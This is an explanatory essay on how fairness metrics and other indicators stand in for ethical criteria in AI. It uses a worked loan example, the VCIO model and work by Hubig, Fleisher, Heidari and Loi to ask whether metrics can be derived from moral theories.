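# Indicators and metrics as proxies for fairness and other ethical criteria

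## What are values, criteria, indicators and metrics?

An indicator is a sign people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. Doctors take a high temperature as a sign of infection, and economists take the unemployment rate as a sign of hardship. In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), auditors, regulators and developers use indicators to judge whether a system is fair, transparent or accountable. Some indicators are numbers, such as the gap between two groups' error rates. Others are questions on a checklist, such as whether a developer has documented where its data came from. The soundness of the ethical judgement depends largely on how the number or checklist answer relates to the value being judged.

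Almost everybody agrees that a system for deciding on loans should be fair. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) reports that two international standards documents on AI describe fairness as treatment, behaviour or an outcome that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and is not influenced by favouritism or unjust discrimination. A bank and its critics could both accept this definition, but because it relies on the word "unjust", they could still disagree about which differences between applicants are unjust and how to find them.

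American lenders and civil rights groups are having this argument in court. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in credit since the 1970s, and for decades its implementing regulation included an "effects test". Under that test, a lender could break the law through a policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever the lender intended. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the test. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to a law firm's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026). In October, two organisations sued to stop the change, according to an announcement from the consumer law centre that represents them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). New Jersey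 had meanwhile adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the mortgage industry sued to block it, arguing that such a rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Part of this quarrel is about what a particular statute authorises, and part is about the ethical question of whether a gap in outcomes between groups counts as discrimination, a sign of it, or neither. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes how people generally share an abstract understanding of fairness but disagree about how to realise it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman writes that people would have to agree on what fairness requires to assess whether a tool is fair, and that they do not agree.

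### From a value to an observable

It helps to separate the levels at which such disagreements arise. *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 report by the interdisciplinary AI Ethics Impact Group, distinguishes four: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). The German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group together.

A value, such as transparency, is a general ethical concern that should guide action. Values are too general to check a system against, so the next level down is the criterion, a normative condition under which the value counts as fulfilled or violated. One of the group's criteria for transparency is that developers disclose the origin of their data sets. Outsiders usually cannot see directly whether a criterion is met, so they look for an indicator, in this case the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The assessor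 then records an observable, which is either a quantity or a graded answer. The group offers three grades for this question. The best is for developers that log all training and operating data comprehensively and keep their data sets under version control. The middle grade is for logging and version control through an intermediary, such as a data supplier, and the worst is for data that nobody logs or documents. A lender that bought its repayment records from a broker and relied on the broker's logs would get the middle grade.

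Each step leaves something out. This lender could improve its record-keeping, reach the top grade, and still leave a rejected applicant with no idea why it refused her. The group therefore lists further criteria for transparency, including disclosure of the model's properties and access to the information in a form its audience can understand. A criterion typically needs several indicators, and a single indicator can serve more than one criterion.

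The same four levels apply to fairness, which the group treats under the value of justice. For a lender, one criterion might be that people who would repay a loan should not be denied it because of the group they belong to. A possible indicator is whether the lender approves such people at the same rate in every group, and the observables are then the approval rates. A fairness metric is an indicator like this one, computed from a system's predictions or decisions, usually by comparing groups. Much of the literature calls these formulas "fairness criteria" or "definitions of fairness". Both names are unfortunate because they confuse the ethical condition with the indicator chosen for it.

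That criterion is also only one of several that someone who values fair lending might adopt. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes three views of equality of opportunity. The narrow view is that decision makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now, so two applicants with the same income and credit history should get the same answer. The middle view is that decision makers should discount some present differences because of how those differences arose. For example, an applicant whose family could not build up savings because banks had refused them credit may deserve better treatment than her savings suggest. The broad view is that society as a whole should allow people of similar ability and ambition to reach similar outcomes. Someone who holds the narrow view and someone who holds the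 middle view can look at the same two approval rates and disagree about whether the rates should be equal.

### One set of loan decisions

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of metric. Two groups, A and B, have 100 loan applicants each. If everyone received a loan, 50 people in A and 20 in B would repay. A lender approves 50 people in A, of whom 40 repay, and 20 in B, of whom 16 repay.

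| Quantity | What it is | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| False positives (FP) | approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| False negatives (FN) | refused, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives (TN) | refused, would default | 40 | 76 |
| Base rate | share of all applicants who would repay | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | share of all applicants whom the lender approves | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
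| True positive rate, TP/(TP+FN) | share approved among those who would repay | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate, FP/(FP+TN) | share approved among those who would default | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value, TP/(TP+FP) | share who repay among the approved | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

"Positive" refers to the outcome that the system predicts, whether or not that outcome is good. In lending the predicted outcome is repayment, so a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. In criminal justice it is usually a new offence, so a false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags as likely to reoffend.

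Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that selection rates are equal across groups. Equality of opportunity, in its narrower technical sense, means that true positive rates are equal. Equalized odds means that both true positive and false positive rates are equal, and predictive parity means that positive predictive values are equal.

An auditor who checked only true positive rates and positive predictive values would conclude that this lender treats the two groups equally. In both groups, people who would repay have an 80 per cent chance of approval, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. But the other two metrics would give the auditor reason to worry. Applicants in A are two and a half times as likely to get a loan as applicants in B, and those in A who would default are four times as likely to get one as their counterparts in B. The ratio of the selection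 rates is 0.4, while a common relaxed form of statistical parity requires at least 0.8. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) connects this form with the "four-fifths rule" of American disparate-impact law.

Both auditors have done their sums correctly. They divided by different things. Take the four people in B who received loans and would default. They make up 0.20 of the approved applicants in B, exactly the proportion in A. They make up only 0.05 of all the people in B who would default, a quarter of the proportion in A. (The first of these fractions, FP/(TP+FP), is the false discovery rate, which writers sometimes confuse with the false positive rate.)

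Some differences between the groups would remain even if prediction were perfect. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 50 people in A and the 20 in B who would repay. Its true positive rates and predictive values would rise to 1 and its false positive rates would fall to 0, but its selection rates would stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, make the general point that statistical parity rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ. Some people will see this as a flaw in the metric, and others as a problem with whatever produced the base rates. Mathematicians have also proved that, outside special cases, several other equalities cannot all hold at once when base rates differ.

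The table also contains information that no real lender has. A lender can calculate selection rates and positive predictive values from its records once the loans have ended. The other three rates depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody can observe, so an auditor must estimate the number.

Calibration applies to scores rather than to yes-or-no decisions. Many systems first give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as a probability of repayment, and then approve everybody above some threshold. Calibration within groups holds if, among people with a score of s, the share who repay is s in every group. Suppose that all 70 approved applicants had a score of 0.8. In both groups 80 per cent of them repay, so that score is calibrated within groups. Among the refused, 10 of 50 would repay in A and 4 of 80 in B. Scores of 0.20 for A and 0.05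 for B would also be calibrated, but to assign them the lender would need to use group membership or something correlated with it. If the lender instead gave all 130 refused applicants a score of 0.11, the score would be about right for the pool, since 14 of them would repay, but too low for A and too high for B. As the philosopher Will Fleisher notes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, calibration overall therefore does not guarantee calibration within groups. Fleisher prefers a weaker version, which the single score of 0.11 also fails. It requires only that people with the same score repay equally often in each group, even if that rate differs from the score.

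Most of these metrics fall into three families, which Carey and Wu state in terms of statistical independence. Independence holds if the decision does not depend statistically on the group. Separation holds if the decision does not depend on the group among people with the same actual outcome. Sufficiency holds if the outcome does not depend on the group among people who received the same decision. The lender does not fully satisfy any of the three. It meets half of separation, because its true positive rates are equal but its false positive rates are not. It also meets half of sufficiency, because approved applicants repay equally often in A and B, but refused applicants would repay at different rates. "Sufficiency" is a statistical term here and does not mean that the property is sufficient for fairness.

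### What an indicator can be to a criterion

The conclusion to draw from a gap or an equality depends on how the indicator relates to the criterion, and Fleisher separates four possible relations. Equality of selection rates can illustrate all four. If it defines fair lending, the rates of 0.5 and 0.2 in the example prove the lender unfair. If it is only a necessary condition, the gap still proves unfairness, but equal rates would not have proved fairness, since the lender might have chosen carefully in group A and at random in group B. If it is only a sufficient condition, equal rates would prove the lending fair, but unequal rates would not prove it unfair. If it is merely evidence, neither result is proof, though the gap gives some reason to suspect unfairness, and a stronger one if the lender has a record of avoiding the neighbourhoods where group B lives.

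People switch between these relations without saying so. As Fleisher describes the practice, an auditor who concludes that a system is unfair because its false positive rates are unequal assumes that equal rates are necessary for fairness, while a developer who trains a model to have equal rates and then declares it fair assumes that they are sufficient. Calling the metric a definition of fairness implies both assumptions. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven such metrics, says that they are "clearly not definitions", and charitably reads researchers who call them definitions as proposing necessary conditions. Hellman makes a weaker claim about the comparison she favours, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, she takes a difference in that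 ratio to be suggestive of unfairness but not constitutive of it.

Some of these positions are logically inconsistent with each other. If equal true positive rates were sufficient for fair lending and equal selection rates were necessary for it, the lender in the example would be both fair and unfair. Anyone who holds both views has to give one up or weaken it to the claim that the metric is evidence about fairness.

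Philosophers also speak of pro tanto reasons, which count for or against something but can be outweighed by other considerations. For example, an applicant's need for a home is a pro tanto reason to lend to her, but a high risk of default may outweigh it. Nothing can outweigh the breach of a necessary condition, so it matters whether unequal selection rates breach a necessary condition or are one consideration among several.

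Indicators raise three questions. The first is whether people can derive an indicator from the criterion it stands for or, as the AI Ethics Impact Group maintains, have to posit it, which means adopting it by a reasoned decision after deliberation. The second is whether indicators are necessary conditions, as the same group holds, and what that would imply when two of them conflict. The third concerns the measured values. If the true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, what has an auditor learned about whether the lender treats people fairly?

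## Why are indicators said not to follow from criteria?

According to the AI Ethics Impact Group, indicators cannot be deduced from criteria and are instead "posited and set through deliberative processes". For example, an auditor may accept the criterion that a lender should not refuse people because of their group if they would repay. The auditor may then decide to compare the approval rates of people who would repay in each group, but logic alone does not lead from the criterion to that indicator. The AI Ethics Impact Group takes the same view of the steps from values to criteria and from indicators to observables in its VCIO model, because a "normative load" runs through all four levels and people have to deliberate again at each one.

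If the group is right, a developer cannot defend a fairness metric just by appealing to fairness, and two auditors can accept the same criterion, reason without error and still adopt different indicators. If the group is wrong, at least one of those auditors has made a mistake that a careful colleague could find.

The group argues for the claim briefly and partly in footnotes. Its first example is someone who values sustainability, adopts resource depletion as a criterion, and then looks for indicators of depletion. The group points out that the choice of value was already normative, and that the choice of indicators depends partly on the available data and partly on norms. For the underlying theory, it cites a 2016 paper on "indicator politics" by Christoph Hubig, a German philosopher of technology who was a member of the group. It also cites the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who published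 a similar hierarchy for engineers in 2013.

### Hubig's lake

In Hubig's example, people who value sustainability want a lake's water to be of good quality, but they apply different criteria. For residents who use the lake as a reservoir, the criterion is drinking water quality, while for fishers it is whether the water supports the food chain on which the fish live. Phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, but a lower level is better for the residents than for the fish, because phosphate feeds the algae at the bottom of the food chain and too many algae spoil the water for drinking.

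The two parties could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the lake had improved. A fall in phosphate would be good news to one and bad news to the other, and no further chemistry would settle the disagreement.

The example supports less than the group needs, though. It shows that the idea of water quality does not settle which criterion to use. Once the residents have settled on drinking water, chemists and toxicologists can tell them a good deal about which substances to measure and which way the numbers should move. The lake is therefore good evidence of a gap between values and criteria, and much weaker evidence of one between criteria and indicators. (The group's own wording is loose here. It calls water quality a "derived value" just after denying that people can deduce criteria or indicators from values.)

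Even then the residents would have to choose a limit. Suppose they need phosphate to stay below one level and the fish need it to stay above another. If the fish's minimum is lower than the residents' maximum, any level between them suits everybody; otherwise, none does. The two limits depend partly on biology, but also on how much risk the residents will tolerate and how large a catch the fishers expect.

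Hubig (2013) had already discussed such disputes in more general terms in *Wie kommen wir zu unseren Werten und wie verbindlich können sie sein?* (roughly, "How do we come by our values, and how binding can they be?"), which considers eight values from a German engineering guideline on technology assessment, including health, safety and environmental quality. People interpret each value differently and so build different standards from it. They also disagree about how a value bears on a particular case. Even people who agree that a circular economy is worth having can differ over whether to keep phosphate, chlorine or plutonium in circulation, because one is thinking of the effort of removing phosphate from waste water, another of accidents when chlorine is transported, and another of the spread of nuclear weapons. Almost any way of putting one value into practice also affects others. For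 example, a hydroelectric dam supplies renewable energy but reduces biodiversity.

### What specification adds

Van de Poel's hierarchy has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, applies it to autonomy. One norm under autonomy is that designers should not manipulate users' decisions. To meet such norms, designers might require that the system always show the available options and their pros and cons. The guide calls the steps between the layers translation and says they are not deductive.

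Philosophers call the downward step specification, a term Henry Richardson gave its technical sense in 1990. To specify a norm is to make it more concrete by adding content that the general norm does not contain, such as who must act, when and by what means. Going up the hierarchy is easier than going down. A designer who is asked why the system should list pros and cons can answer that it does so for the sake of users' autonomy. But a designer who started from autonomy might instead have given users a day to change their minds, or the number of a person to call.

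Van de Poel has since made specification part of a longer process. In *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), designers identify values with the people affected, specify them and deal with conflicts between them. They then test prototypes to see whether the design embodies the values, and they keep watching for side effects and for changes in the values themselves. This process does not treat specification as a deduction, because a valid deduction would not need to be checked again once the product is in use.

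Still, added content does not by itself show that derivation is impossible. Take the criterion that developers disclose the origin of their data sets. Add the fact that a certain lender bought its repayment records from a broker, and it follows that the lender should disclose this purchase. The conclusion contains something that the criterion did not, yet the reasoning is deductive and the extra premise is a plain fact. If auditors could fill every gap with facts of this sort, "positing" would be an odd word for what they do, since they would only be applying a rule. The group's claim is interesting only if some of the missing premises are themselves value judgements. (A moral theory might supply those premises, but then the indicator would follow from the theory and not from the criterion.)

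One of the group's own indicators for transparency shows why indicators do not follow from criteria. The indicator is whether the developer, "taking into account efficiency and accuracy", has used the simplest and most intelligible model. In a note, the group concedes that this would need further specification, because someone has to strike a balance between a model that works well and one that people can follow. For example, a lender might have to choose between a ten-line scoring rule that misjudges 14 applicants in 100 and a neural network that misjudges 12. Even if the lender knows all the relevant facts about both, it still has to judge whether two fewer mistakes matter more than having a rule that applicants can read and check. It cannot derive that judgement from the criterion that developers should disclose the properties of their models.

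### One ideal and two metrics

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) write that researchers usually start from an ideal of fairness, specify a metric that measures how far a system departs from it, and then modify the algorithm to reduce the departure. The ideals are too general and abstract to fully determine the fairness metrics, so researchers have to make further value judgements along the way.

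The main example is the ideal that membership in a protected group, such as a race or religion, should be irrelevant to who gets what. One researcher may express this statistically and require that decisions be independent of group membership. Another may express it causally and require that the average causal effect of membership on decisions be negligible. Both researchers share this ideal, but their requirements call for different information and can lead to different verdicts on the same case.

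The earlier example of a lender that approved half of group A and a fifth of group B shows how. Suppose the applicants come from two towns, a prosperous one in the north and a poorer one in the south, and the lender approves 60 per cent of northerners and 10 per cent of southerners, whatever their group.

| Town | Applicants in A | Approved in A | Applicants in B | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
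| North | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| South | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

The lender still does badly on the statistical metric. The result on the causal metric depends on how the two groups came to live where they do. If A and B are language communities, and most people speak the language of the town where they grew up and still live, then a southerner raised in the other language would have had the same chance of a loan, so the causal effect of group membership is zero. If A and B are instead ethnic groups, and northern landlords refused for decades to rent homes to people in B, then membership affects where people live and, through that, whether they get a loan. The average effect is then the full 30 percentage points, provided nothing else connects group and town.

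Both histories fit every number in the table. Fazelpour and Lipton note that an analyst can compute statistical metrics from the joint distribution of the variables, but the other metrics require a faithful causal model of how the data arose, and sometimes nobody has one. The difference between the two metrics is therefore partly a matter of fact.

But facts do not settle all of the disagreement. In the case of the language communities, even if two auditors knew the whole history of both towns, one would still report a gap of 30 points and the other no effect. They disagree about whether the ideal concerns how loans end up distributed or the role group membership played in distributing them. Some causal metrics allow group membership to influence a decision along "legitimate pathways", so even in the landlord case the auditors would have to agree on whether a weak local economy, in a town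 that B's members did not freely choose, is one of those pathways.

People can always derive an indicator from a criterion by making the criterion precise enough, but choosing between the possible precise versions requires a value judgement. For example, "irrelevant" can mean "uncorrelated" or "without causal effect", and once someone says which, the corresponding metric follows. A defender of derivation could therefore argue that the ideal was merely ambiguous. However, many of the people who accepted the vague criterion will not accept its precise replacement.

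### Limits, groups and data

Auditors who agree on a metric still have to decide how large a gap they will accept. Under the usual limit of 0.8 for the ratio of selection rates, a lender with a ratio of 0.82 would pass, although the ideal of irrelevance, in its statistical form, points to a ratio of 1. Chance is a reason for some tolerance, since even a lender who ignored group membership would rarely have exactly equal rates. How much to allow depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent lender compared with missing a guilty one. The AI Ethics Impact Group describes such limits on observables in its own scheme as "negotiable".

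The auditors also have to decide whom to compare. The lender made 70 loans to 200 applicants. If 100 of the applicants were under 40 and 35 of those got loans, the approval rate was 35% in both age groups, and an auditor who looked only at age would find no disparity. Fazelpour and Lipton complain that fairness metrics focus on legally protected groups as if no other comparison mattered. An employer who marks staff down for their height or weight, when neither affects the job, also wrongs them. Some wrongs do not show up in any comparison. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to everyone without regard to the facts of the case. The prisoners have a legitimate complaint even though the judge treats all groups equally.

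The available data often influence the choice of indicators. Böschen, Sotoudeh and Stelzer (2019) make this point in *Indicator work* about technology assessment, in which researchers advise governments on the consequences of new technologies. They describe a project from 2003 to 2006 in which a research institute investigated, for a ministry in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, whether producing energy from the grass on surplus grassland would be sustainable. The project began with fifteen general rules of sustainability. A workshop of experts and stakeholders judged seven of them relevant, and discussions among experts turned these into eighteen indicators. More indicators would have covered more of what the rules require, but each one would have added to the cost and made the results harder to take in. The researchers also had to decide what to include in the assessment, such as whether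 to count the energy used to make artificial fertiliser.

Missing data are the weakest argument that indicators do not follow from criteria, because they are a practical limit that better data would remove. An auditor who cannot calculate true positive rates may use selection rates instead, without thinking them a better sign of fairness. Better data would not settle where to draw the boundary around the grassland, because even if the fertiliser figures are easy to get, the researchers still have to decide whether they belong in the assessment.

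People can dispute the last step, from indicator to observable, as much as the others. Böschen's *Indicator Politics* (2025) analyses the tobacco industry's resistance to regulation using categories he traces to Hubig. The industry fought over what would count as showing that smoking caused cancer, not over whether governments should protect people from health hazards or regulate cigarettes if they caused cancer. It demanded the strictest standard of proof, which took researchers about fifty years to meet. European regulators of chemicals, by contrast, moved from demanding evidence of actual damage, such as cancer or genetic mutations, to acting on signs of possible harm, such as a substance's persistence in the environment and its tendency to build up in living things. They were still trying to protect people from dangerous substances, but they now used different tests to identify those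 substances, and environmental chemists took over some of the authority that toxicologists and physicians had held.

The AI Ethics Impact Group uses "indicator politics" for any negotiation over indicators, including an honest one. Böschen uses the phrase more narrowly, for the tactical use of indicators to win support for a one-sided description of a problem, such as presenting nuclear power stations as climate neutral while leaving out uranium mining. The difference matters because the claim that people posit indicators does not imply that they do so in bad faith, or that all choices are equally good.

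### If indicators are necessary conditions, can people deduce them after all?

In the footnote, the group denies that people can deduce indicators from criteria, then claims that indicators "form necessary conditions for the fulfilment of criteria". The two claims look inconsistent. If a criterion cannot be met unless its indicator is met, anybody who knows that the criterion is met can deduce that the indicator is met. Likewise, if developers ought to meet the criterion and cannot do so without meeting the indicator, it seems to follow that they ought to meet the indicator.

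The two claims are consistent if "cannot be deduced" refers to the conditional "if C, then I" and "necessary" describes how the indicator works once people have accepted it. Some conditionals follow from the meaning of the words. Anyone who understands the terms can work out that an equilateral triangle must have at least two equal sides. People discover others, as when biologists find that a species of fish cannot survive below a certain level of oxygen. On the group's view, the conditional that links a criterion to an indicator usually has neither source. People argue about it and adopt it. They can then infer I from C, and the absence of C from the absence of I, but they cannot deduce the conditional itself from C.

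A committee can decide that no developer will get a top rating for transparency without documenting its data, but that doesn't make documentation necessary for transparency itself. Consider a small lender whose only data are its own past loans. It tells this to every applicant who asks, but keeps no log of its data. The lender meets the criterion, which was to disclose the data's origin, but fails the indicator "Is the data's origin documented?" Someone who insists that transparency requires documentation has to say that the lender has not really disclosed anything. It would be more natural to say that transparency doesn't require documentation, or that documentation is instead necessary for an outside assessor to be able to check what the lender says.

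When a system fails an indicator, people can generally conclude either that it does not meet the criterion or, if they are more confident that it does, that meeting the criterion does not require passing the indicator. They cannot draw the second conclusion if the requirement follows from the meaning of the words, and they hardly can if it rests on well-tested biology. They can if it rests on an agreement, unless the parties have also agreed to stand by it in awkward cases.

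The word "necessary" looks even stranger under Richardson's idea of specification, because meeting the specific norm implies meeting the general one, not the reverse. Giving a tenth of one's income to a food bank is one way to help people in need, but it isn't necessary, because there are many other ways. It becomes necessary only in a derivative sense, if the members of a congregation decide to fulfil their duty to help in this way. A member who then gives nothing to the food bank has not done what they agreed, even if she has spent every weekend nursing her neighbour.

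Hubig's earlier paper contains a sense of "necessary" that would fit. Hubig separates means, which are things or events sufficient to bring about other events, from ends, which are states of affairs that people want and think they can bring about. People order their ends by which is a necessary condition of which. His deliberately silly example is someone who takes a job at a university because it is the necessary condition for a permit to park free in the city centre. The job is necessary only within that person's plan, since residents may well have permits without working at a university. Hubig explains that ends form chains of necessary conditions, not sufficient ones, because events can always upset a plan, so reaching the lower end never guarantees the higher.

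If the group means "necessary" in this way, its position is coherent and rather modest. Documentation is a necessary part of the plan that a community of developers, regulators and users has chosen for pursuing disclosure, and a developer that skips it owes the others an explanation. But the group seems to want more, since it also infers from "necessary" that nobody may weigh one indicator against another or substitute one for another. If an indicator is necessary only within a plan, that inference holds only until someone proposes changing the plan.

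### Principles between values and criteria

Perhaps the steps between the levels are too large, and adding another level would make them smaller. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) insert principles between values and criteria and call the result the VPCIO model. They think well of the AI Ethics Impact Group's model, and Hillerbrand had been a member of the group, but they find that its report, *From Principles to Practice*, never makes clear what a principle is.

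Martin and colleagues define a value as a desirable state and recognise three: understanding, justice and well-being. Principles are norms about how to act, and they concern what is right, whereas values concern what is good. There are higher-level and lower-level principles, and the higher ones are about as abstract as the principles of medical ethics. Martin and colleagues give several reasons for adding principles. Principles are less abstract than values and so link them to the criteria, most published guidelines on AI already consist of principles, and some of those principles are widely accepted. In an earlier comparison of guidelines, conventions and laws, the researchers had found close to a consensus.

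Martin and colleagues developed the model for a robot that uses AI to survey places with acute radiation hazards, then tried it on a system that swaps faces in pictures for entertainment. The choice is sensible because the two cases have so little in common. Whether the people in a picture agreed to its use is an obvious question for face-swapping, but it hardly arises for a robot measuring radiation in an evacuated building. Martin and colleagues do not expect the same indicators to work for both, and they describe their model as a blueprint that people must adapt, and perhaps modify, for each context and use.

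The new level does help with the gap in Hubig's lake example. "Water quality" alone does not settle the dispute between the residents and the fishers, whereas a principle that people's basic needs come before commercial uses would favour drinking water. Someone has to adopt that principle, and the fishers may object, but the two sides would then be arguing about a rule for action. If Martin and colleagues are right about the consensus, people who argue about AI will often already share such a rule.

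Principles do less to close the gap between criteria and indicators, because they sit at a level above the criteria. A principle of transparency may explain why developers should disclose the origin of their data. An assessor who accepts both the principle and the criterion still has to decide whether to ask for a log, a data sheet or a plain answer to an applicant's question, and which replies are good enough.

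## Can a moral theory yield a metric?

Someone who believes that people can derive fairness metrics may compare ethics to astronomy. Astronomers cannot predict an eclipse from the law of gravitation alone, but they still derive its date, rather than posit it, when they add the positions of the sun, the moon and the earth. The criterion that a lender should not refuse people because of their group is too thin to imply a metric, but a theory of justice includes an account of which inequalities are acceptable and why. A metric may follow logically from such a theory and the facts about a particular lender.

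Several philosophers and computer scientists have written out derivations of metrics from moral theories, some with proofs. Whether these derivations refute the AI Ethics Impact Group depends on where their premises come from.

### From equality of opportunity to error rates

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) starts from equality of opportunity. Economists who study this ideal divide the influences on a person's prospects into circumstances, for which she is not accountable, and "effort", which covers everything for which she is accountable. Opportunities are equal if people who make the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

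To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues assign each person two quantities. Her effort-based utility, D, is what she should receive given only the things she is accountable for. Her actual utility, A, is what she does receive. Her advantage, U = A − D, is positive if the system's mistakes help her and negative if they hurt her. In the version of the ideal they take from the American philosopher John Rawls, people with the same D should face the same distribution of U, whatever their group.

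In the earlier lender example, A is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and D is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default. Someone who would repay has an advantage of 0 if approved and −1 if refused, so the principle requires equal true positive rates. Someone who would default has an advantage of 1 with a loan and 0 without one, so the principle also requires equal false positive rates. Together these requirements are equalized odds, which the lender fails because its false positive rates are unequal.

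If D is instead 1 for everybody, the same principle requires equal selection rates, which is statistical parity. Mathematics gives no reason to prefer either premise. As Heidari and colleagues point out, anybody who uses equalized odds for this reason assumes that people with the same outcome are equally deserving, although outcomes may reflect past injustice. If northern landlords kept a woman's family in the poorer town, and she would default because wages there are low, her D is 0 under this assumption.

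Effort can depend on circumstances. Suppose education counts as effort, and Alice and Bob each have five years of it, Anna has three, and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version compares Alice with Bob. The economist John Roemer's version, a form of luck egalitarianism, compares Alice with Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex. Alice and Ben should then have the same prospects, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

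Heidari and colleagues derive equal predictive values, both positive and negative, from Roemer's version. They have to assume that a person's predicted outcome reflects what she is accountable for and that her actual outcome is what she receives. In their example, an online course tells students whether they are predicted to pass an oral exam, based on how they have studied. Students who fail must wait a year to try again. Passing is the benefit, and students are arguably responsible for their predictions because they are responsible for how they studied. Students predicted to pass should therefore be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

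The proof also relies on Heidari and colleagues' convention that a student can have only two ranks, "predicted to pass" and "predicted to fail". But if half of one group and a fifth of another are predicted to pass, a student at the 70th percentile of the first group is predicted to pass, while a student at the same percentile of the second is predicted to fail. Roemer's principle, taken literally, would require comparing these two students, and equal predictive values would not follow.

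Heidari and colleagues also simulated what can happen when people use a metric whose premises are false. They trained models to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities and assumed that predictions affected mostly white neighbourhoods differently from the others. An existing fairness method quickly brought the difference in errors between the two groups to zero, but it left the disadvantaged group with much lower average welfare than a model trained to maximise the welfare of whichever group was worse off. They made up the utility functions for illustration, so the simulation shows that equalising errors can leave a disadvantaged group with lower welfare than another model would, but not how large the loss would be in real cities.

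### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, put the idea in a more general form. Let J, the justifier, be whatever feature justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, merit or responsibility. Let U be the benefit or harm that a person gets from the decision, and let G be her socially salient group, meaning one that shapes how people treat each other in many areas of life. A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if people with the same J can expect the same U whatever their G:

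E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′), for every j and every pair of groups g and g′.

The principle applies to procedures that make mistakes, each of which is unjust to somebody. Loi and colleagues call a court unfair if it convicts 30 per cent of innocent black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, even if race did not cause the difference. They do not call it unfair merely because it happens to convict slightly more innocent people born on odd dates than on even ones.

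Different choices of J and U lead to different metrics. Loi and colleagues prove the results for equalized odds and sufficiency, and the other two rows of this table follow from the same formula.

| What justifies unequal outcomes (J) | What counts as the benefit (U) | Metric | The lender's rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Getting a loan | Statistical parity | 0.50 and 0.20 |
| Whether the applicant would repay | Getting a loan | Equalized odds | 0.80 and 0.80 among those who would repay; 0.20 and 0.05 among those who would default |
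| The lender's decision | Repaying | Sufficiency | 0.80 and 0.80 among the approved; 0.20 and 0.05 among the refused |
| The town where the applicant lives | Getting a loan | Statistical parity within each town | 0.60 and 0.60 in the north; 0.10 and 0.10 in the south |

The lender passes only if living in the prosperous town justifies a better chance of a loan. Some people would accept that, since local wages affect whether borrowers can repay. Others would reject it because of what the landlords did.

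Equalized odds has a natural application. Suppose a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. Equalized odds follows if only the prospect of leaving justifies the payment and the payment is the only benefit. Loi and colleagues' example for sufficiency is less natural. A company lets amateurs drive a racing circuit and warns off those it considers likely to die. Sufficiency follows if drivers who ignore the warning have no claim to survive, and if neither the pleasure of racing nor any injury short of death counts. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory ad hoc, to show that a moral theory can yield sufficiency.

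The premise about benefits matters even when it doesn't change the metric, because it determines which group has grounds for complaint. A larger share of would-be defaulters get loans in group A than in group B. If a loan is good for whoever gets it, the would-be defaulters in A are better off, and B has grounds for complaint. If a loan that ends in default ruins the borrower, they are worse off, and A has grounds for complaint. Equal false positive rates follow from either premise.

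Fair equality of chances therefore needs the justifier, the measure of benefit and the list of groups to be supplied from outside. Loi and colleagues acknowledge this and want the principle to be compatible with many theories of justice. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) extends the principle to systems that generate text and images, and leaves the same three choices open.

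### When is statistical parity justified?

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) test whether the history of an inequality could settle which metric to use. They start with a framework by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues that distinguishes the qualities a decision maker wants to know about from the evidence it can observe. Under that framework, statistical parity is appropriate if the groups are equal in those qualities but the evidence makes them look unequal.

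Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. They call whatever then affects its development "life's bias". In an example they take from Reuben Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. One possible reason is that lenders gave men more time to pay, which makes the records misleading. Another is that more women raise children alone, in which case the records are accurate but the difference may still be unjust. The natural rule is then to enforce statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias has been unjust.

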